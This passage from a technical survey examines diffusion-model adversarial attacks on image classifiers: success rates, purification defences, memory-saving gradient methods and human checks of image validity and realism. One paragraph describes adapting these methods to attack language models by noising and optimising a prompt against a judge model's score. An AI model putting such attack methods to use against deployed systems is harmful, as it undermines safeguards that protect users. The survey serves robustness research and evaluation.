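Two additions help the images fool unseen classifiers. The attack applies classifier guidance during the last ten denoising steps. It also averages the gradient over several versions of the picture, made by mixing the final result with earlier estimates and randomly resizing, padding or brightening the mixture. In the version with approximate gradients, the two additions together raised average success on unseen classifiers from 48.3% to 75.3%.

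Jiang and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ten classifiers, which got 6.8% of the unaltered photographs wrong on average. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, APA with full gradients fooled ResNet-50 99.7% of the time and the other nine classifiers 88.0% of the time. ACA's rates were 88.3% and 59.5%. The best attack without a diffusion model, Natural Color Fool, fooled the other nine 41.9% of the time. The researchers report image-quality scores but no human labels.

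### Why the quality figures disagree

The table gives success rates against ResNet-50 on ImageNet with full access to the classifier, along with similarity to the reference image. Lower LPIPS and higher SSIM mean greater similarity.

| Attack | Source of the figures | Fooled ResNet-50 | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffuser | Dai and colleagues | 95.4% | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| AdvDiffuser | Huang and Tang | 91.4% | 0.14 | 0.83 |
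| DiffAttack | Dai and colleagues | 92.8% | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| DiffAttack | Huang and Tang | 87.0% | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| AdvDiff | Dai and colleagues | 99.8% | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| ScoreAdv | Huang and Tang | 97.6% | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| ACA | Jiang and colleagues | 88.3% | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| APA, full gradients | Jiang and colleagues | 99.7% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

AdvDiffuser's designers measured an LPIPS distance of about 0.05 for attacks on defended ResNet-50s, a third or a quarter of what the other two groups found. Dai and colleagues had to write their own version of AdvDiffuser, which may explain part of the gap. They also report an SSIM of 0.21 for AutoAttack, a pixel attack limited to 8/255, which looks odd because such small changes normally leave a photograph's structure mostly intact.

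Each group's own attack comes out best or nearly best in its comparison, and the groups used different images and settings, so the table can't be used to rank attacks across papers. It does support the claim that diffusion attacks fool an undefended ResNet-50 most of the time. The similarity scores can't replace human ratings like those Fazlija and colleagues collected.

### Purification defences

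Diffusion models can also defend a classifier. DiffPure, published in 2022, adds noise to each incoming image and then denoises it, so that small adversarial changes disappear before classification. ScoreAG has a purification mode that generates a new image from noise and steers it towards the incoming one. Kollovieh and colleagues note that the defender can't tell which images an attacker has altered, so purification has to process all of them without damaging the unaltered ones.

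Images from a diffusion attack should be harder to purify, because a diffusion model has already removed whatever it treats as noise. The table shows success rates before and after DiffPure. The second set of "after" figures comes from subtracting Huang and Tang's reported reductions from the "before" figures, assuming these reductions are in percentage points.

| Attack | ResNet-50, Dai and colleagues | Inception-v3, Huang and Tang |
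|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack (AutoAttack or PGD) | 95.1% → 22.2% | 94.2% → 43.0% |
| DiffAttack | 92.8% → 30.6% | 88.5% → 54.4% |
| AdvDiffuser | 95.4% → 28.9% | 89.1% → 55.7% |
| AdvDiff | 99.8% → 41.6% | 91.4% → 71.0% |
| ScoreAdv | Not tested | 93.4% → 74.7% |

In both experiments, DiffPure stopped more of the pixel attacks than the diffusion attacks. The groups got different results for how well it works, though. AdvDiff lost 58 points in one experiment and 20 in the other.

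Jiang and colleagues tested attacks on an adversarially trained Inception-v3, using ViT-B as the surrogate. APA with full gradients fooled the target 72.5% of the time without purification and 71.2% with DiffPure, while ACA's rate rose from 59.8% to 63.7%. The rates stayed high partly because purification itself causes errors, raising the target's error rate on unaltered photographs from 6.8% to 15.4%.

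Another possible reason is that some attack images no longer show their original class, so purification can't restore it. This may be happening with AdvDiff's untargeted version, which pushes images away from the correct label even though the diffusion model is instructed to generate that class. After DiffPure, it still fooled ResNet-50 75.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the targeted version, but its FID was worse (22.8 compared with 16.2). Either a more transferable attack or less recognisable objects would produce this result, and it would take human labels to distinguish between them.

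All these experiments created the images without taking the purifier into account. An attacker who included it in the search would probably do better.

### Where the methods fail

The guidance strength is hard to set. If it is too weak, the denoising steps remove the adversarial change and the classifier gives the right answer. Huang and Tang found that stronger guidance raised ScoreAdv's success rate but eventually damaged the images. AdvDiff normally uses a strength of 0.7 on ImageNet, and a strength of 10 produced noisy textures. Strong guidance can also turn the image into a real member of the target class. Only the diffusion model's class label counteracts this, and the attack doesn't separately check that the image still shows the labelled class.

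That protection is weaker when the generator takes text instead of ImageNet's class numbers. A model trained on captions has not learned ImageNet's boundaries between similar breeds or species, so it may draw a sidewinder when the caption names a Saharan horned viper. Class names can also be ambiguous. ImageNet has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine. Latent attacks avoid some of this difficulty by starting from a labelled photograph, though the caption still influences every denoising step.

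The main weakness of latent attacks is that reconstructing a picture changes it, even without an attack. When Jiang and colleagues ran APA's first stage with no attack, they measured an SSIM of 0.85 between the photographs and their reconstructions. The reconstructions rarely fooled the classifiers, whose average error rate rose only from 6.8% to 7.6%.

One version of APA adjusts the code, and another adjusts the numerical form of the caption instead. The code version fooled unseen classifiers 88.0% of the time, with an SSIM of 0.69. The caption version fooled them 62.1% of the time, with an SSIM of 0.82, so most of its structural change may come from reconstruction.

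Automatic quality ratings can miss this problem. NIMA scored ACA's altered versions higher than the original photographs (5.38 versus 4.99). Stable Diffusion tends to make attractive pictures, and NIMA doesn't compare them with the originals.

### Beyond image classifiers

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to other systems. Jiang and colleagues extended APA to object detectors and to models that answer questions about pictures. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* describes attacks on face recognition that redraw part of a face or add make-up while keeping the person's identity.

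The survey also reports that researchers are adapting the image methods to attack language models. In the text version of DDIM inversion, the attacker converts a harmless prompt into numbers, adds noise, and adjusts the result during denoising to optimise a score from a judge model. Such an attack has no class label to preserve. The survey finds that there is still much less work on text than on images.

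## Memory and computing time

An attack that adjusts a photograph's latent code must compute a gradient, which measures how each number in the code affects the classifier's output. Turning the code into a picture takes many denoising steps, and storing the intermediate results needed to compute the gradient through all of them can fill the memory of a large graphics card. Attackers can save memory by doing more computation, taking fewer denoising steps or accepting a less accurate gradient.

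### Why memory grows with the number of steps

With DDIM, one denoising step on the latent $z_t$ is

$$z_{t-1} = a_t z_t + b_t\, \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, C)$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise-predicting network, *C* is the caption, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed numbers. An attack that starts at step τ repeats this τ times, decodes the result and computes the classifier's loss *L*. Backpropagation then works from the image back to the code:

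$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = a_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{t-1}} + b_t \left(\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial z_t}\right)^{\!T} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{t-1}}$$

The matrix in the last term depends on $z_t$, so it differs at every step. Applying it requires the output of every layer of the network at that step, and the program normally stores these outputs during the forward run. Twenty steps therefore need about twenty times as much memory as one. The latents take up almost none of it, since Stable Diffusion compresses a 224 × 224 image to 28 × 28 × 4 = 3,136 numbers.

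Earlier attacks typically changed the latent with only about a tenth of the denoising chain left to run. *IDATA* attributes such short chains to limited memory and to gradients that become unstable over many steps. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* gives another reason for DiffAttack to change the latent late, which is that the early denoising steps set a picture's layout, so changing the latent before them can distort the content. If that is right, more memory alone won't let an attacker use the whole chain.

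### Steps that can run backwards

A program could avoid storing the intermediate states if it could recover each one from the next. DDIM inversion does this only approximately. The attack in *IDATA*, published in 2026, gets around the problem with two copies of the latent, $z^x$ and $z^y$, each updated using a prediction made from the other. It adapts the idea from EDICT, an earlier method for inverting diffusion models exactly. One denoising step is

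$$u^x_t = a_t z^x_t + b_t\, \epsilon_\theta(z^y_t, t, C), \qquad u^y_t = a_t z^y_t + b_t\, \epsilon_\theta(u^x_t, t, C)$$

$$z^x_{t-1} = p\,u^x_t + (1-p)\,u^y_t, \qquad z^y_{t-1} = p\,u^y_t + (1-p)\,z^x_{t-1}$$

The second line mixes the copies to keep them close together. The inverse undoes the four operations in the opposite order:

$$u^y_t = \frac{z^y_{t-1} - (1-p)\,z^x_{t-1}}{p}, \qquad u^x_t = \frac{z^x_{t-1} - (1-p)\,u^y_t}{p}$$

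$$z^y_t = \frac{u^y_t - b_t\, \epsilon_\theta(u^x_t, t, C)}{a_t}, \qquad z^x_t = \frac{u^x_t - b_t\, \epsilon_\theta(z^y_t, t, C)}{a_t}$$

Every input to the network is already known when the program needs it, as in a normalizing flow's coupling layer. The attack uses these equations as follows:

1. The program runs the inverse steps on the photograph's two identical latents to reach step τ, and adds a change δ to them.
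2. It denoises the pair, keeping only the current state, then decodes both copies and computes the loss.
3. Starting from the finished pair, it recovers the previous pair and keeps the layer outputs for that one step.
4. It backpropagates through the step, discards the outputs and repeats until it reaches τ.
5. It uses the gradient to adjust δ and returns to step 2, for 20 rounds in all.

At any moment the program holds the layer outputs of only one step, so this part of the memory doesn't grow with depth.

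The inverse is exact in algebra, but a computer's arithmetic introduces rounding errors. From the equations, mixing multiplies the gap between the copies by *p*² at each denoising step, which shrinks it by about 14% at the published setting of *p* = 0.93. Running the steps backwards widens the gap again, so over 20 steps the mixing alone magnifies a rounding error in the gap about 18 times.

### Restricting the change to low frequencies

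*IDATA* limits δ to the coarse part of the latent. A Haar wavelet transform converts each 2 × 2 block of latent numbers into one value proportional to their average and three values for the differences between them. The attack changes only the average, so all four numbers in a block change by the same amount. Each position in the latent corresponds to 8 × 8 pixels, so a block covers 16 × 16 pixels. Later denoising steps can still turn the change into finer detail.

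The argument for this restriction is that coarse structure keeps its meaning in a half-noisy latent while fine detail quickly loses it. Changes to the fine detail would then mostly exploit quirks of the surrogate classifier and leave visible artefacts. The ablation supports only half of this argument:

| Version | Fooled unseen classifiers, average | LPIPS | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 67.1% | 0.162 | 37.9 GB |
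| Low frequencies only | 64.4% | 0.143 | 37.9 GB |
| Reversible steps only | 67.3% | 0.159 | 13.1 GB |
| Both | 65.0% | 0.138 | 13.1 GB |

The restriction made the pictures more similar to the originals but lowered the success rate by two to three points. It might still help at a fixed level of similarity, which this table doesn't test.

Reversible steps cut peak memory by almost two thirds and barely affected the other results. If a single step needs roughly 13.1 GB, each extra step in the ordinary method adds about 1.3 GB, and all 50 steps would need about 77 GB.

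Even without the memory limit, the best starting point was partway through the chain. *IDATA* required an average LPIPS of at most 0.14, and within that limit its attacks transferred best when they started 20 steps from the finished image. Starting 24 steps away exceeded the LPIPS limit. This fits the explanation given for DiffAttack, that starting further back changes too much of the picture.

### Comparison with DiffAttack, ACA and VENOM

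The table shows the average rate at which images made against each surrogate fooled ten other classifiers, according to *IDATA*. The Inception-v3 column is recalculated from the individual results, because the published averages for that surrogate include its result on itself. Nobody checked the images' validity, and the classifiers already misclassified about 11% of the unaltered photographs.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | Swin-B | Mixer-B | FID | LPIPS |
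|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 60.9% | 34.6% | 61.2% | 53.1% | 62–66 | 0.13–0.14 |
| ACA | 60.5% | 36.7% | 64.2% | 55.2% | 77–85 | 0.38–0.39 |
| VENOM | 55.6% | 36.1% | 51.5% | 52.1% | 65–80 | 0.17–0.21 |
| IDATA | 62.7% | 37.6% | 65.0% | 56.6% | 60–64 | Below 0.14 |

IDATA leads in every column, but only by one or two points over the best of the other three. The unaltered photographs have an FID of 57.8, so IDATA's FID is close to the best possible. Its low LPIPS is partly due to its search, which includes LPIPS in the loss.

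IDATA's clearest advantage is against defended classifiers. With Mixer-B as the surrogate, it fooled four adversarially trained classifiers 62.8% of the time on average, compared with 61.0% for ACA, 57.8% for VENOM and 47.5% for DiffAttack. Purification with DiffPure lowered IDATA's success rate by 6.8 points, about half as much as it lowered the rates of the other three.

The VENOM figures are doubtful. *VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) reports that images made with its untargeted version against ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 71.0% of the time and the transformer ViT 40.6%. *IDATA* reports almost the reverse, 35.9% and 68.5%. The two papers report similar results for DiffAttack, so the discrepancy is more likely to come from how they ran VENOM than from the photographs they used.

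### The price of reversibility, and a simpler alternative

*IDATA* reports no running times, but its equations allow a rough comparison with DDIM. Each reversible step needs two noise predictions, where a DDIM step needs one. If backpropagating through a prediction takes twice as long as making it, a DDIM step takes three units of time, one forward and two backward. A reversible step takes eight: two forward, two to recover the earlier state and four backward. The attack would therefore take about 2.7 times as long as with DDIM.

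Checkpointing, a standard technique in training neural networks, saves memory with less computation than reversible steps. The program stores the latent at the start of each step but discards the layer outputs, then recomputes them one step at a time during backpropagation. By the same count, this takes four units per step, a third more than the ordinary method and half as much as reversible steps.

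The twenty latents that checkpointing stores have 3,136 numbers each and take about a quarter of a megabyte in total, so checkpointing should need about as little memory as the reversible method. The ablation in *IDATA* compares reversibility only with storing everything, which makes the memory saving look more dependent on the new method than it is. Reversibility also has the benefit of finding the photograph's code without DDIM inversion's approximation error.

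### Fewer steps and estimated gradients

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SCA*, shortened the chain to between 10 and 20 steps using a faster sampling method called DPM-Solver++. A short chain normally makes inversion less accurate, so they used a different kind of inversion. The program adds independent random noise to the photograph at each level, which gives a series of noisy pictures $x_1$ to $x_T$. It then calculates what noise each denoising step would have to add to get from one picture to the next:

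$$z_t = \frac{x_{t-1} - \hat\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\hat\mu_t$ is the denoised picture that the sampler predicts and $\sigma_t$ is the usual amount of fresh noise. Replaying the steps with these stored noises reproduces the photograph. The attack keeps the noises fixed and changes only $x_T$. It also uses a detailed caption from a language model to help preserve the content.

Even with so few steps, Pan and colleagues report that computing the exact gradient ran out of memory. Earlier attacks, including ACA, used a shortcut called skip gradient, which treats the finished latent as a fixed multiple of the starting noise, $\partial x_0 / \partial x_T \approx 1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$. These attacks use only the gradient's sign, so the constant makes no difference. The shortcut assumes that a direction that fools the classifier in the finished latent also fools it in the noise. It needs no memory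 for the chain of steps, so ACA doesn't belong among the attacks that *IDATA* describes as backpropagating through many steps.

Pan and colleagues instead estimate the effect of the chain by random probing. If *D* is the whole denoising process, the estimate is

$$\nabla_{x_T} L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial D} \cdot \frac{1}{N\sigma} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[D(x_T + \sigma\delta_n) - D(x_T)\big]\,\delta_n$$

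where each $\delta_n$ is a random direction and σ is a small number. The program only runs the chain forwards, so it never has to store layer outputs, but each probe takes another complete run. In a test with ViT-B as the surrogate, probing fooled four unseen classifiers 57% of the time on average, compared with 23% for skip gradient. The gap probably depends on the short chain, because ACA does well with the shortcut.

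Exact gradients may still be worth the extra memory and computing time. Jiang and colleagues' attack fooled unseen classifiers about 13 percentage points more often with exact gradients than with approximate ones.

On an A100, a data-centre graphics card, SCA took 9.85 seconds per image and ACA took 125.33. Pan and colleagues also report a higher average success rate for SCA, but their averages include the surrogate for SCA and exclude it for ACA. On the nine unseen classifiers alone, the two attacks have almost the same average success rate for every surrogate (59.3% and 59.5% with ResNet-50, for example). SCA's advantages are that it is faster and keeps the image closer to the original photograph, with an LPIPS of 0.14 compared with 0.60 for ACA.

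### Guidance without the chain

Guided attacks don't need the chain's gradient at all. VENOM decodes the latent after a denoising step, computes the classifier's gradient for the target label $y_a$ on that picture, and adds a running average of these gradients to the latent:

$$v_t = \beta v_{t+1} + (1-\beta)\,\nabla \log p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1}), \qquad z^*_{t-1} = z_{t-1} + s\,v_t$$

In VENOM, the gradient passes through the classifier and the decoder but not through earlier denoising steps, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. *IDATA* wrongly lists VENOM among the attacks that backpropagate through many steps.

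VENOM also has a switch that turns off the adversarial push as soon as the picture fools the classifier and turns it back on if later denoising undoes the effect. If two full attempts fail, the push stays on. On pictures generated from text, the switch reduced FID from 36.1 to 15.1, and adding the running average reduced it to 14.5.

The less resource-intensive gradient still works well on photographs. In tests by Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues, the untargeted version fooled Inception-v3 about as often as DiffAttack did (71.0% and 70.8% of the time) and the image classifier Mixer-B slightly less often (59.4% and 61.1%). Its success rate on ViT was ten points lower than DiffAttack's, and its FID was worse, at 62.2 compared with 55.8. The targeted version transferred much less well, fooling the same three classifiers 17% to 46% of the time.

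An attack that uses little memory can still be slow. Huang and Tang run 1,000 denoising steps three times for each image, with two noise predictions per step, for a total of 6,000 predictions. IDATA's 20 rounds of 20 reversible steps take about as much computation as 3,200 predictions by the count above. The attacks use different diffusion networks, so we can't calculate a ratio of running times from these counts, but they show that guidance can take as much computation as a long search.

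### What a full ImageNet run would cost

The table uses the times published by Pan and colleagues to estimate how long it would take to attack every image in ImageNet's validation set (50,000 images) and training set (about 1.28 million). It assumes that the attacks run one after another on a single A100.

| Attack | Seconds per image | All validation images | One pass through the training images |
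|---|---|---|---|
| SCA | 9.85 | 137 GPU-hours | 3,500 GPU-hours |
| ACA | 125.33 | 1,741 GPU-hours | 44,600 GPU-hours |

Dunn and colleagues' search of BigGAN's activations took roughly one minute per image. At that rate, processing the validation set would take 833 GPU-hours. Runs of this size are expensive for a university group but possible, since the work is easy to divide among many GPUs. Ten GPUs could finish the SCA run in 14 hours and the ACA run in about a week.

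In adversarial training, the classifier changes as it learns, so the defender has to make new attack images throughout. A common schedule for ResNet-50 passes through the training set 90 times. Generating new images with SCA for every pass would take about 315,000 GPU-hours, or 36 years on one GPU, not counting the training itself. Reusing one set of images would take less computing time but would leave the classifier vulnerable to a new search for attack images.

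### How many images researchers test

Most evaluations use about 1,000 photographs. *IDATA*, Pan and colleagues, and Huang and Tang all used that number for ImageNet, which is 2% of the size of its validation set. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues also generated 2,330 pictures from text.

With 1,000 photographs, a success rate of 60% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. With all 50,000, the margin would be about 0.4 points. Testing two attacks on the same photographs cancels some of the chance variation, but IDATA's lead of one or two points could still shrink or disappear on another thousand. IDATA leads with all four surrogates, but these comparisons use the same photographs, so they are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be.

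A thousand photographs also means about one per class, which is too few to tell which classes are easy to attack. The text-generated pictures cover fewer classes still. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues dropped every label, such as "drake" and "black widow", for which a ResNet-50 misclassified an ordinary generated picture, which left 466 of the 1,000. This filter raised the classifier's accuracy on unattacked pictures from 40% to only 72%, so success rates for this test start from an error rate of 28%.

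### Above 512 × 512

Reversible steps and checkpointing stop memory use from growing with depth, but it still grows with resolution. Stable Diffusion's latent has 64 × 64 positions for a 512 × 512 picture and 128 × 128 for a 1,024 × 1,024 one, so most layer outputs become four times as large. A full self-attention map has an entry for every pair of positions, so it becomes sixteen times as large. Modern software can compute attention without storing the whole map, but DiffAttack's loss uses the maps, so this saving is harder to apply.

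*IDATA* gives high-resolution images as a reason to save memory, but it resized its ImageNet test images to 224 × 224, and Huang and Tang did the same, so neither experiment shows how well the attacks work on large images. Poursaeed and colleagues attacked 1,024 × 1,024 images, but these were faces from a GAN, which produces an image in one pass and has no denoising chain to store.

Extra resolution would make little difference to the attack on many ImageNet classifiers, because they first shrink every picture to about 224 × 224 pixels. If the original is 1,024 × 1,024, each pixel the classifier receives is roughly an average of 21 original pixels. Averaging is linear, so at least 95% of the dimensions in which the large picture can vary have no effect on the classifier's input.

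Fine detail therefore matters mainly to human viewers. An attacker could search at low resolution and add the enlarged change to the original photograph, as Dolatabadi and colleagues did with normalizing flows. High-resolution searches make more sense for classifiers with larger inputs, such as EfficientNet-B7, which usually takes 600 × 600 images. They could also help if the software shrinks pictures by keeping individual pixels instead of averaging, since the attacker could then change only the pixels that the software keeps.

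## Checking that the image still belongs to its class and looks real

A program can count how often an attack fools a classifier, but people have to judge how many of the images still show the intended class. Many researchers who attack ImageNet classifiers skip this check.

Validity and realism need separate questions, because an image can have either without the other. Suppose an attacker uses a generator to make an image of a basenji and gets a flawless beagle instead. People would take the image for a real photograph, but a classifier that labels it "beagle" would be correct. Conversely, if the attacker added a bright red tint to a photograph of a green lizard, people would still see a lizard but would know the photograph had been altered.

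### The corrected success rate

Let *S* be the share of attempts that fool the classifier, and *V* the share of those fooling images that people still assign to the intended class. The corrected success rate is

$$S_{\text{corrected}} = S \times V$$

Dunn and colleagues' 2019 attack with BigGAN fooled an ImageNet classifier over 99% of the time, but nobody checked what the images showed. In the same group's 2020 attack, about 58% of the images passed the human check, counting those that BigGAN had generated incorrectly before the attack as failures. If the same share of the 2019 images were valid, the success rate would fall to about 57% (0.99 × 0.58). The two attacks work differently, so this only illustrates how large the correction can be.

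*V* has to be measured on the images that fooled the classifier, because they are more likely than others to be defective. In Dunn and colleagues' MNIST test, about a third of the ordinary GAN digits were defective.

If a paper instead reports validity over all its images, *W*, readers can only work out a range:

$$\max(0,\ S + W - 1) \;\le\; S_{\text{corrected}} \;\le\; \min(S, W)$$

For *S* = 50% and *W* = 80%, the corrected rate could be anything from 30% to 50%. For *S* = 99% and the same *W*, it must be between 79% and 80%, so the distinction matters mostly for weaker attacks.

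Song and colleagues measured *V* for digits and faces but not *S*. Papers on ImageNet tend to have the opposite gap.

ImageNet requires another correction, because an image may still show the intended class while the classifier's new answer is also correct. If the new answer were correct for one in ten of the valid images in the example, the 57% would fall to 52%.

### Why people find ImageNet hard to label

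ImageNet's creators searched the internet for pictures of a class and asked people whether each picture showed it. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) point out that a label can seem plausible until people see the alternatives. For example, annotators accepted "passenger car" for a school bus and "quill" for a feather boa. If a researcher shows workers an attack image and asks only "Is this a passenger car?", they can make the same mistake, which would make the attack seem more valid than it is.

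*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) says that asking untrained annotators to choose from all 1,000 classes is infeasible, so it gives them a short list of candidate labels for each image.

Beyer and colleagues used a similar procedure on the whole validation set. They collected candidate labels from six classifiers and kept the original label when all six agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged up to eight labels at a time, answering "yes" or "no" if they were 95% sure and "maybe" otherwise. A statistical model then estimated each person's error rate and combined the answers.

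How annotators' votes are combined affects which labels are accepted. Beyer and colleagues compared crowd labels with those of five computer vision experts on 256 images. With a simple majority vote, 90.8% of the crowd's labels were right, but they included only 71.8% of the labels the experts had accepted. Most attack studies use a majority vote, so they may reject some valid images. Many of the missing labels are probably for secondary objects, though, so the error should be smaller for the main object in a picture.

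Adding more crowd workers doesn't solve the problem for similar species. Volkov and colleagues cite a finding that one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd labels on fine-grained categories. For animal images, Beyer and colleagues counted ImageNet's original label as a sixth vote because it often came from an expert website. A generated animal has no such source, and it may combine features of two species.

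### How often the official labels are wrong

An attack on a real photograph inherits that photograph's label, including any mistakes. Estimates of the number of mistakes vary with the method:

- Beyer and colleagues found no acceptable label for 3,163 of the 50,000 validation images, or 6.3%. For the remaining images, several classifiers matched the new labels more often than ImageNet's own labels did. The best classifiers had an error rate of about 9%, so the original labels must be wrong for at least roughly that share.
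- Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the validation labels are wrong. They used a method called confident learning to find suspicious labels, and five crowd workers checked each one, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) explains. Errors that the software didn't flag are missing from the count, which is why the figure is a minimum.
- Volkov and colleagues' 2026 figure is about 12%, from a check of every image by trained annotators.

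The share of images with several correct labels varies even more. It is 14.9% in Beyer and colleagues' data, Volkov and colleagues put it at 33.3%, and *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports roughly 40% for 625 selected classes.

Some of these images contain several objects. In Beyer and colleagues' labels, 87% of the pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor and 78% show a keyboard. Picking one of the correct labels at random would match ImageNet's label for this class only 29.9% of the time. Other images have several labels because ImageNet contains near-duplicate classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and changing a classifier's answer from one to the other is not a successful attack.

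In a careful check, workers would therefore choose from a short list containing the intended class, the classifier's new prediction and a few similar classes, and could tick more than one. They would also see unaltered photographs mixed in among the attacked images, to show how often workers reject these too.

### A contest about birds and bicycles

Brown and colleagues tried to avoid these problems in their 2018 contest by asking only whether a photograph showed a bird or a bicycle. The defender's classifier could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and a single confident mistake would break the defence.

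A classifier that always abstained would never make a mistake. To rule this out, the eligibility rules required a defence to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images and get all of those labels right. It could still abstain on any attack image.

Attackers had full access to the classifier, including its code and weights, and could submit up to ten images a day. At least three people would check each image. All of them had to say that it definitely contained one class and definitely not the other, and that they were confident no other judge would disagree. The object had to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off. It had to be real or a photorealistic rendering, not a toy or a painting. Defenders could appeal to a review board.

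These rules for validity are very strict, but none of the questions asks whether the picture has been edited. A picture of a purple bicycle would count as valid if every judge was sure it showed a bicycle.

Half of the prize money was for the first defence to survive 90 days of attacks. The rest was for attackers, with a small prize for each defence they broke. The organisers did not set the total in their proposal.

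In September 2018, Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* invited people to enter a warm-up with fixed attacks, held before the contest. The table shows accuracy on the 80% of images for which each classifier was most confident. The pixel attack stays within a fixed limit, and the boundary attack looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer.

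| Classifier | Clean images | Rotations and shifts | Pixel attack | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet, trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect score doesn't show that the last classifier could resist an unrestricted attack, because the warm-up attacks were known in advance. Brown and colleagues had warned about this in their proposal, with the example of a worthless defence that stopped the pixel and boundary attacks by adding random noise to the image and rounding the classifier's output.

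The main contest apparently never started. In April 2020, the organisers were still verifying the perfect score and preparing to launch, according to the copy of the project page in Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome*. As of December 2025, Brown and colleagues' code had not changed since September 2020. Ecosyste.ms' *Issues* lists a user's question titled "Has this contest been abandoned ?" and a later question about the project's status, which was still open when the index recorded it.

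### How SCOOTER measures realism

SCOOTER is a method for testing whether people notice that an attack has altered a photograph. *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024) proposed recruiting 690 people for each of three attacks and having them rate images on a slider from −100 to +100. The study that Fazlija and colleagues published in 2025 covered six attacks, with 50 to 74 people for each and 346 in all. It replaced the slider with a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

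The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, at a base rate of £9 an hour. Participants first had to read five colour-blindness test images correctly, then pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Those who passed rated 50 real photographs, 50 attack images and six attention checks, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more checks. Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 remained. Some of those who failed the colour test seem to have been careless, since they never chose the option for an image without a digit.

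Fazlija and colleagues took photographs from ImageNet's validation set and used Beyer and colleagues' labels to remove every image with no valid label or more than one. They then chose photographs that the target classifier labelled correctly with high confidence, and removed those with watermarks, borders or other signs of editing. This left 2,966 photographs. The target was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes, so an attack usually had to make larger changes to fool it.

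### Testing for similarity instead of difference

Most experiments test whether two groups differ. If such a test finds no significant difference, the groups may be alike, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the groups are closely alike.

Let *D* be the average rating of real photographs minus the average rating of attack images. The researchers treated a difference of up to 0.2 points as negligible. To show that an attack is imperceptible, the data must rule out both of these possibilities at the 5% level:

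$$D < -0.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad D > 0.2$$

Each participant saw a different random selection of images, so the estimate of *D* comes from a mixed-effects model, which allows for some people being stricter and some images looking stranger than others.

The sample size and the 0.2 limit came from a simulation. Fazlija and colleagues repeatedly drew 50 participants at random from each of the first three experiments and recalculated the averages. For real photographs, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.026 to 0.036, and the most extreme were almost 0.2 away from the original average.

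The published spread probably understates the uncertainty. Two groups of 50 drawn from the same 61 people share most of their members, so they differ less than two independent groups would. Assuming nobody appeared twice in a group, correcting for this overlap gives a standard error of about 0.06 for all three experiments, roughly twice the published spread. Fifty people are still enough to detect the differences the study found, because they were larger than one point.

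### Results for six attacks

Three of the attacks (cAdv, Natural Color Fool and SemanticAdv) change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture. The other three attacks (ACA, DiffAttack and AdvPP) use diffusion models. AdvPP looks for images that the classifier gets wrong and that are close in meaning to the original, as measured by a diffusion model fine-tuned for the task.

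| Attack | Fooled the target (class not checked) | Average rating, attack images | Average rating, real photographs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

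All six attacks failed the equivalence test by a wide margin. Even AdvPP's difference was more than five times the limit.

Among the diffusion attacks, DiffAttack tended to smooth textures and distort written text, while AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed the background. ACA produced essentially new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals.

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success rate is unrelated to how noticeable it is, but the table suggests a trade-off. The rank correlation between success rate and difference is 0.71, although six attacks are too few to be confident about it. AdvPP had the most convincing images but fooled the target only about 240 times in 2,966 attempts, perhaps because it changed the photographs so little.

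Ratings from different experiments are hard to compare directly. The real photographs came from the same set each time, but their average rating ranged from 0.59 to 1.03, a difference more than twice the 0.2 limit. Participants rated them lowest when the other half of the images came from AdvPP and ACA, and took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the other experiments. The convincing fakes seem to have made participants suspicious of the real photographs.

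cAdv did much worse here than in Bhattad and colleagues' own study, where people preferred the altered image 47% of the time. The more robust target is one likely reason, since it forces the attack to make stronger changes. The studies also asked different questions, and the pairs in Bhattad and colleagues' study probably made the changes harder to spot.

SCOOTER doesn't measure validity, because the participants never said what the images showed. The success rates in the table therefore can't be corrected for invalid images, and ACA's rate is especially uncertain because its images differed so much from the originals.

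### When automatic measures mislead

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so most researchers use automatic measures instead. The three most common are FID, LPIPS and SSIM.

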